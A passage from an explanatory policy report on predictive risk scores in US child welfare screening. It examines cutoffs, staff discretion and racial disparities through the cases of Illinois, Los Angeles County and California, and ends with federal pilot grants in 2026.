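Evidence from other places is too broad to show whether firmer cutoffs would make screening safer or fairer. Eiermann's *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* used data from more than a million investigations in 121 counties. Where agencies adopted predictive tools, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children and more often among high-risk children. These results are encouraging, but they concern investigators' conclusions after a visit rather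 than agencies' decisions about whom to visit.

### The choices behind a cutoff

In its 2023 audit of Allegheny's tool, the ACLU questions the cutoff itself. It argues that technical decisions made while building the tool act as policy decisions, although few people outside the project had a say in them.

A ranked scale labels some families "high risk" however low the actual danger is, and using a household's highest score pushes larger families towards the cutoff. This may affect Black families more, since Rittenhouse and colleagues found that reports involving Black children tended to list more children. If a county used the average score instead, or set the cutoff at a fixed probability of removal, different families would face a compulsory visit.

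The other example is the use of records that parents cannot change, such as time in jail or past treatment for mental illness. A supervisor who hears that a parent has recovered can close the report if the cutoff is only a default, but under a binding cutoff the old record would be enough to require an investigation each time someone called.

Making the cutoffs binding would have raised another problem in Oregon, which had separate thresholds for racial groups. The state would have had to investigate one child but not another with the same predicted risk because they were of different races.

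The developers' evidence that racial gaps narrowed comes from a system in which supervisors could override the algorithm, so it does not rebut these objections to a binding rule.

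## Why other agencies stopped, declined or placed the score elsewhere

Most US child welfare agencies don't use a predictive score, so they have never had to decide how binding a cutoff should be. Illinois bought a tool and dropped it, mainly because of doubts about its accuracy. Los Angeles County dropped one for the same reason and later adopted another, which flags families only after screening. California built a tool but never put it into use. The state objected mainly to racial bias and intrusion, but it also advised against tying a score to any particular decision, which bears on staff discretion.

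| Outcome | Agency | Tool or proposal | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used and withdrawn | Illinois | Rapid Safety Feedback | End announced December 2017 |
| Used and withdrawn | Oregon | Screening score | End announced May 2022 |
| Built or tested, never deployed | Los Angeles County | Project AURA | Pilot finished October 2014 |
| Built or tested, never deployed | California | Statewide risk model | Work ran from 2016 to 2018 |
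| Declined before building | California | A score for every child | Rejected in 2019 |
| Deployed at a different stage | Los Angeles County | Label on open investigations | Since August 2021 |

### Illinois and the 99 percent alerts

The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services used the Rapid Safety Feedback tool to look for children at risk of death or serious injury. Eckerd Connects, a Florida nonprofit, developed it in Hillsborough County, according to The Chronicle of Social Change's *Illinois Drops Rapid Safety Feedback Predictive Analytics Tool*. In Illinois, Eckerd and a for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology, mined the department's files and gave children named in abuse allegations a score from 1 to 100. The Chicago Tribune's *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says* calls the tool central to the reforms George Sheldon promised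 after becoming director in 2015.

Sheldon's successor, Beverly Walker, announced the end of the $366,000 programme in December 2017. She said it "didn't seem to be predicting much" and hadn't predicted any of the bad cases, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software* reports that the tool missed two children under two who died after repeated abuse allegations. It gave about 4,100 children a 90 percent probability of death or serious injury within two years, and gave 369 children a 100 percent probability. If the 90 percent figure had been accurate, about 3,700 of the 4,100 would have died or been seriously injured.

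The nonprofit Eckerd said in its *Response to Chicago Tribune story* that a score showed how closely a child's circumstances matched those of past victims and was not a probability. It said the wording on the department's web portal had been confusing and that it had corrected this once it learned of the problem. Eckerd also recommended that only experienced staff trained on the model use the scores, not frontline caseworkers.

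A blog post, *Flaws in stupid horrible algorithm revealed because it made numerical predictions* (2018), quotes an alert that the Tribune had published. The alert gave two children, aged one and four, a 99 percent probability of serious harm or death in the next two years. Child care agencies told the newspaper that such alerts alarmed them.

The Illinois case comes closest to a problem of discretion in how staff read the score. A trained reviewer who knew that 99 meant a close match could open the file and disagree, but a caseworker who took it as a forecast would find it very hard to close the case, even if the rules allowed it. Walker's stated complaint, however, was about bad predictions, not about how much weight staff gave them.

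Eckerd blamed the data, saying that the department had acknowledged multiple errors in the records it supplied and that better records would have produced different results. The department's next steps partly support this. It wanted to change how it indexed and linked investigations, and it considered asking for a law that would let it keep records of unproven allegations. A model can't count earlier reports that the agency has filed under another name or had to erase. However, cleaner records would not have fixed the misleading percentages.

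The Tribune reported in May 2017 that Sheldon had worked closely with Eckerd in Florida before the Illinois department hired it, according to *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017), which put the contract at $375,000. Walker did not cite the cost or the connection as a reason for stopping.

### Los Angeles County's Project AURA

Los Angeles County tested a tool with a similar aim but never deployed it. The county's Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) worked with the software company SAS to develop the Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment (AURA), which scored the likelihood that a child known to the department would come to a tragic end. The main public account is *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* (Nash, 2017), a memo by the retired judge who ran the county's Office of Child Protection.

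By the end of the pilot in October 2014, AURA had correctly identified 171 children at the highest risk and wrongly flagged 3,829 others, so about 96 percent of its warnings were false. Nash thought that so many false alarms could overwhelm the department. He also objected that SAS's model was a "black box", so staff could not see what determined a score. The county had stopped pursuing the project by the time he wrote.

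NCCPR, an advocacy group that wants Colorado to ban these tools, gives much the same account of AURA's end in its 2022 piece *In child welfare, where do ethics reviews come from?* It stresses that the tool's predictions of something terrible were wrong 95 percent of the time.

The two counts add up to exactly 4,000, which suggests that the pilot examined a fixed number of the highest scores. If so, the false alarm rate depended partly on the length of the list. Deaths and severe injuries are so rare that, even with a good model, most children on such a list would suffer neither.

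Nash worried that caseworkers would blindly trust a score even when other information contradicted it, but he raised this about predictive tools in general and did not give it as a reason for dropping AURA. His evidence about the county's existing tool, a risk checklist from the same SDM family as Oregon's, suggested the opposite problem, since several caseworkers said they filled it in mainly to document decisions they had already made.

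Los Angeles County had also reviewed 1,211 children who had died, nearly died or suffered another critical incident. The checklist's manual recommended opening a case for children rated at high or very high risk unless staff gave a reason not to. Among the reviewed children with those ratings, staff had opened a case for 304 of the 471 whose allegations they substantiated, but for only 5 of the 167 whose allegations they didn't. Like Allegheny's early screeners, Los Angeles staff followed the allegation much more closely than the risk rating.

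Nash recommended keeping the checklist, retraining staff, and setting the level of manager who must approve the closure of a high-risk report. These steps would have narrowed discretion over a tool the county already had. He advised the county to do no more than monitor predictive models.

### California's statewide model

The California Department of Social Services began its own project in 2016 with the Children's Data Network, a research group. The project was initially meant to help with screening. A deputy director said the model should give social workers better information on past cases when they first took a call, according to The Chronicle of Social Change's *California Bets on Big Data to Predict Child Abuse*. Los Angeles, Monterey and San Francisco counties took part, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *California Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model Proof of Concept*.

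The researchers had built a statewide model for California by 2018 "for evaluative purposes only", according to slides in Los Angeles County DCFS's *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (2022). NCCPR writes that the state "scrapped" the project, which is fair, though screeners had not been using the scores.

In a 2018 ethical review, Brett Drake and Melissa Jonson-Reid considered four uses for such a model: supporting RED teams like Colorado's, choosing families for prevention services, researching how to help families after children return home, and checking the quality of past screening decisions.

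The state replied in 2019 and disagreed with the reviewers on several points, including their view that a model could ethically include race. It said that leaving race out would not remove bias, because other variables are correlated with race, but that including it would add more bias. Oregon also noted these correlations but reached the opposite conclusion.

California's department also rejected "universal-level risk stratification", the scoring of every child, including those whose families have had no contact with the agency. It called the practice unethical and a violation of privacy, and said it would not adopt it "now or in the future", though California had never planned such a tool. Allegheny County has a separate algorithm that attempts to score children at birth, according to NCCPR.

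The department advised the state not to use a model at any specific decision point, though it said a model might help to manage staff assignments or identify families who would benefit from services. This advice came closest to addressing discretion, since it would leave screeners with no score to follow or overrule. However, the objections that NCCPR quotes from the reply are about bias and privacy, and do not mention staff deferring to a score.

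NCCPR, citing a news story in *The Imprint*, adds that the department thought the model was missing real safety threats and could worsen racial bias. NCCPR itself makes the common objection that such models predict the agency's own actions. It also argues that Drake was a poor choice of independent reviewer because he and the model's lead developer, Emily Putnam-Hornstein, have co-written an article on race in child welfare and hold similar views.

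The date California finally gave up the project is unclear. In January 2021 the ACLU of Northern California was still asking the state for records of its predictive modelling (*Public Records Act request regarding use of predictive risk modeling*, 2021). A year later NCCPR wrote that it had thought the model was still in development. Outsiders had reason to complain of secrecy, but there is no sign that secrecy was among the state's own reasons for stopping.

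### A label for investigations that are already open

Los Angeles County took up the state's suggestion and in August 2021 launched a new model in three regional offices, Belvedere, Lancaster and Santa Fe Springs. The developers included Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, who had also built Allegheny's tool. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes the design.

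If the counsellor's report about the hungry nine-year-old reached the Los Angeles hotline, the screener would use an SDM checklist that the state requires and would see no predictive score. The model would run overnight, and only if the county decided to investigate. It flags the 10 percent of investigations it rates most likely to lead to foster care within two years. If the boy's case were flagged, the words "enhanced support" would appear the next morning in a management report that supervisors already used. The label requires at least one child aged 10 or under, so the boy's case could receive it, but a case involving only his fourteen-year-old sister could not.

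Everyone working on the investigation can see the label, including the caseworker who visits the family, but nobody sees a number. If the report is urgent, the caseworker may have to start before the label appears.

Los Angeles County doesn't require staff to do anything in response to the score. It suggested practices and left the choice to each office. A supervisor might review the family's history with the caseworker before the first visit, consult a senior manager at the start of the investigation, or bring in a community organisation early. The county therefore has a cutoff but no default decision for staff to override.

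Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues say that placing the model between decision points ensures that it supports decisions without dictating them. That is true of screening, but the caseworker and supervisor know about the label when they decide whether to substantiate the allegation, open a case or seek a removal. Allegheny and Douglas withheld scores from investigators to avoid influencing those decisions. Los Angeles shares the label because staff need to plan the extra help together.

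The developers tested the model on records from 2016 and 2017. About 57 percent of the children it would have labelled entered foster care within two years, compared with 9 percent of the others. The model would have labelled 41 percent of all the children who entered care. But roughly a third of the children who entered care did so because of the current investigation, which left little time to prevent their placement.

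The published figures also show how often each group would have received the label:

share labelled = (share of removed children who had the label × removal rate) ÷ removal rate among labelled children

For Black children this is 0.484 × 0.197 ÷ 0.580, or about 16 percent. The same calculation gives about 10 percent for white children and 9 percent for Hispanic children. Black families therefore get more of whatever the label brings, whether that is useful help or more suspicion from caseworkers.

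The county carried out more than 42,000 investigations in 2023, so if the new model labelled a tenth of them, it would produce around 4,200 labels a year, about as many as the warnings AURA gave in its pilot. If the label were a prediction of death, nearly all of the new warnings would also be false. Of 19 children in the developers' data who died by homicide, 10 would have received the label beforehand, but so would thousands of children who didn't die, about 10 percent of them. The new model looks far more accurate because it predicts removal, which happened to 14 percent of investigated children, and because a false alarm takes up some of a supervisor's time but doesn't lead to anyone being told that a child may die.

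The county also uses the model to review screening decisions without showing screeners a score. It lists closed investigations of Black children that the model rated as low risk, that involved no allegation of physical or sexual abuse, and that ended with nothing substantiated and no case opened. Reviewers listen to the original hotline calls and ask whether the county could safely have screened the reports out. These reviews may lead to new screening policies, but they do not interfere with the screener's judgment on each call.

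NCCPR accused the county of secretly using the tool for three months without giving the community a chance to object. The county's slides list a community town hall in June 2021 and one for parents in July, both before the launch. NCCPR's complaint about the ethical review is stronger, because the project's web page at first offered only the 2018 review written for the state. The same two reviewers later updated it and found no ethical concerns beyond those raised by earlier practice.

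In September 2024 Los Angeles County decided to keep the tool permanently and extend it to three more offices. The county DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* (2024) reports significant improvements in child safety between August 2021 and December 2023, with no increase in racial disparities. It doesn't give the size of the improvements. The county had not picked the pilot offices at random, and the Children's Data Network, which led the model's development, worked on the analysis. FREOPP gives a figure for the fall in deaths and near-deaths, but two versions of its 2026 paper credit the same figure to different counties, so it is not good evidence for either.

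### Who uses scores now

Lists of current users may be out of date. StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, published in December 2025, still includes Oregon, more than three years after Ho and Burke reported that the state was dropping its tool.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024) and FREOPP's paper both list Arapahoe County, Colorado, among the users. According to FREOPP, Colorado counties also use models to assign caseloads. There appears to be no public account of when Arapahoe's RED teams see a score, whether they must look at it, or whether any score presets a decision.

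In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, supervisors received scores during investigations in the trial by Baron and colleagues. Jason Baron told StateScoop that the tool nudges supervisors and workers to pay particular attention to a family, "but not in any prescriptive way". A high score is not an instruction to remove a child. Safe and Stable Futures says the tool also supports hotline screening and quality reviews, but the rules for using it at the hotline don't appear to be public.

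Idaho has gone further than either county by showing intake workers a score statewide, as Oregon once did. It planned a pilot for January 2026 and a statewide launch in March, and FREOPP described the model as deployed by June. Lance McCleve, a state health official, told StateScoop that the score helps workers pause and take a more complete view before they decide. According to FREOPP, the model also helps supervisors send lower-risk reports to other services, but it is unclear whether any score triggers such a referral by default.

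Agencies that hold back from using screening algorithms seem to worry more about the quality of their data than about staff discretion. Erin Dalton, director of Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, told StateScoop that states fear their data are too poor. In Dalton's experience, systems for sharing data between agencies matter more than data quality.

### Federal encouragement and its conditions

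The federal government began promoting these tools more actively in late 2025. An executive order in November urged states to use predictive analytics, and in December the Administration for Children and Families, the federal agency that oversees child welfare funding, held a roundtable with 21 state and local agencies. Its March 2026 issue brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, lists hotline screening first among the possible uses.

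The brief overstates the weakness of manual tools when it says they have "minimal predictive accuracy". Nash cites a 2014 study of California's SDM risk checklist in which 13.4 percent of families rated at very high risk had a child removed after a later investigation within 18 months, compared with 1.5 percent of those rated low. The criticism also does not apply well to Oregon's screening checklist, which is not designed to predict anything.

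On 28 May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families offered $6 million for pilot projects in predictive analytics (*ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, 2026). Under the grant terms in *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), each project should explain how it will set and evaluate its risk thresholds, "including opportunities for clinical overrides". A cutoff that nobody could override would be hard to reconcile with those terms. The terms do not specify who may override or whether they must give a reason, so Allegheny's presets and Larimer's optional score could probably both qualify.

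In August the agency chose ten recipients from 21 applications: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each was to receive about $600,000 for three years from 30 September 2026. Some plan to use models to sort hotline calls, and others will work on foster placements or paperwork, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Alex Adams, who heads the agency, said all the projects focus on "decision support, not decision making". States without a grant can still claim half of certain costs from the federal government.

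That phrase leaves most of the design unspecified, since Allegheny also describes its preset decisions as support. In its announcement, *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026), the Indiana Department of Child Services promises staff training and a governance structure but doesn't specify who will see a score or when.

As far as the law allows, recipients may not spend the money on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including related research. The terms don't make clear whether this covers a study of racial gaps in screening, or a review of hotline calls like the one in Los Angeles. The restriction could make the results harder to judge, because the agency's brief lists smaller disparities as a possible benefit of these tools, and a state can't confirm that benefit without measuring disparities.
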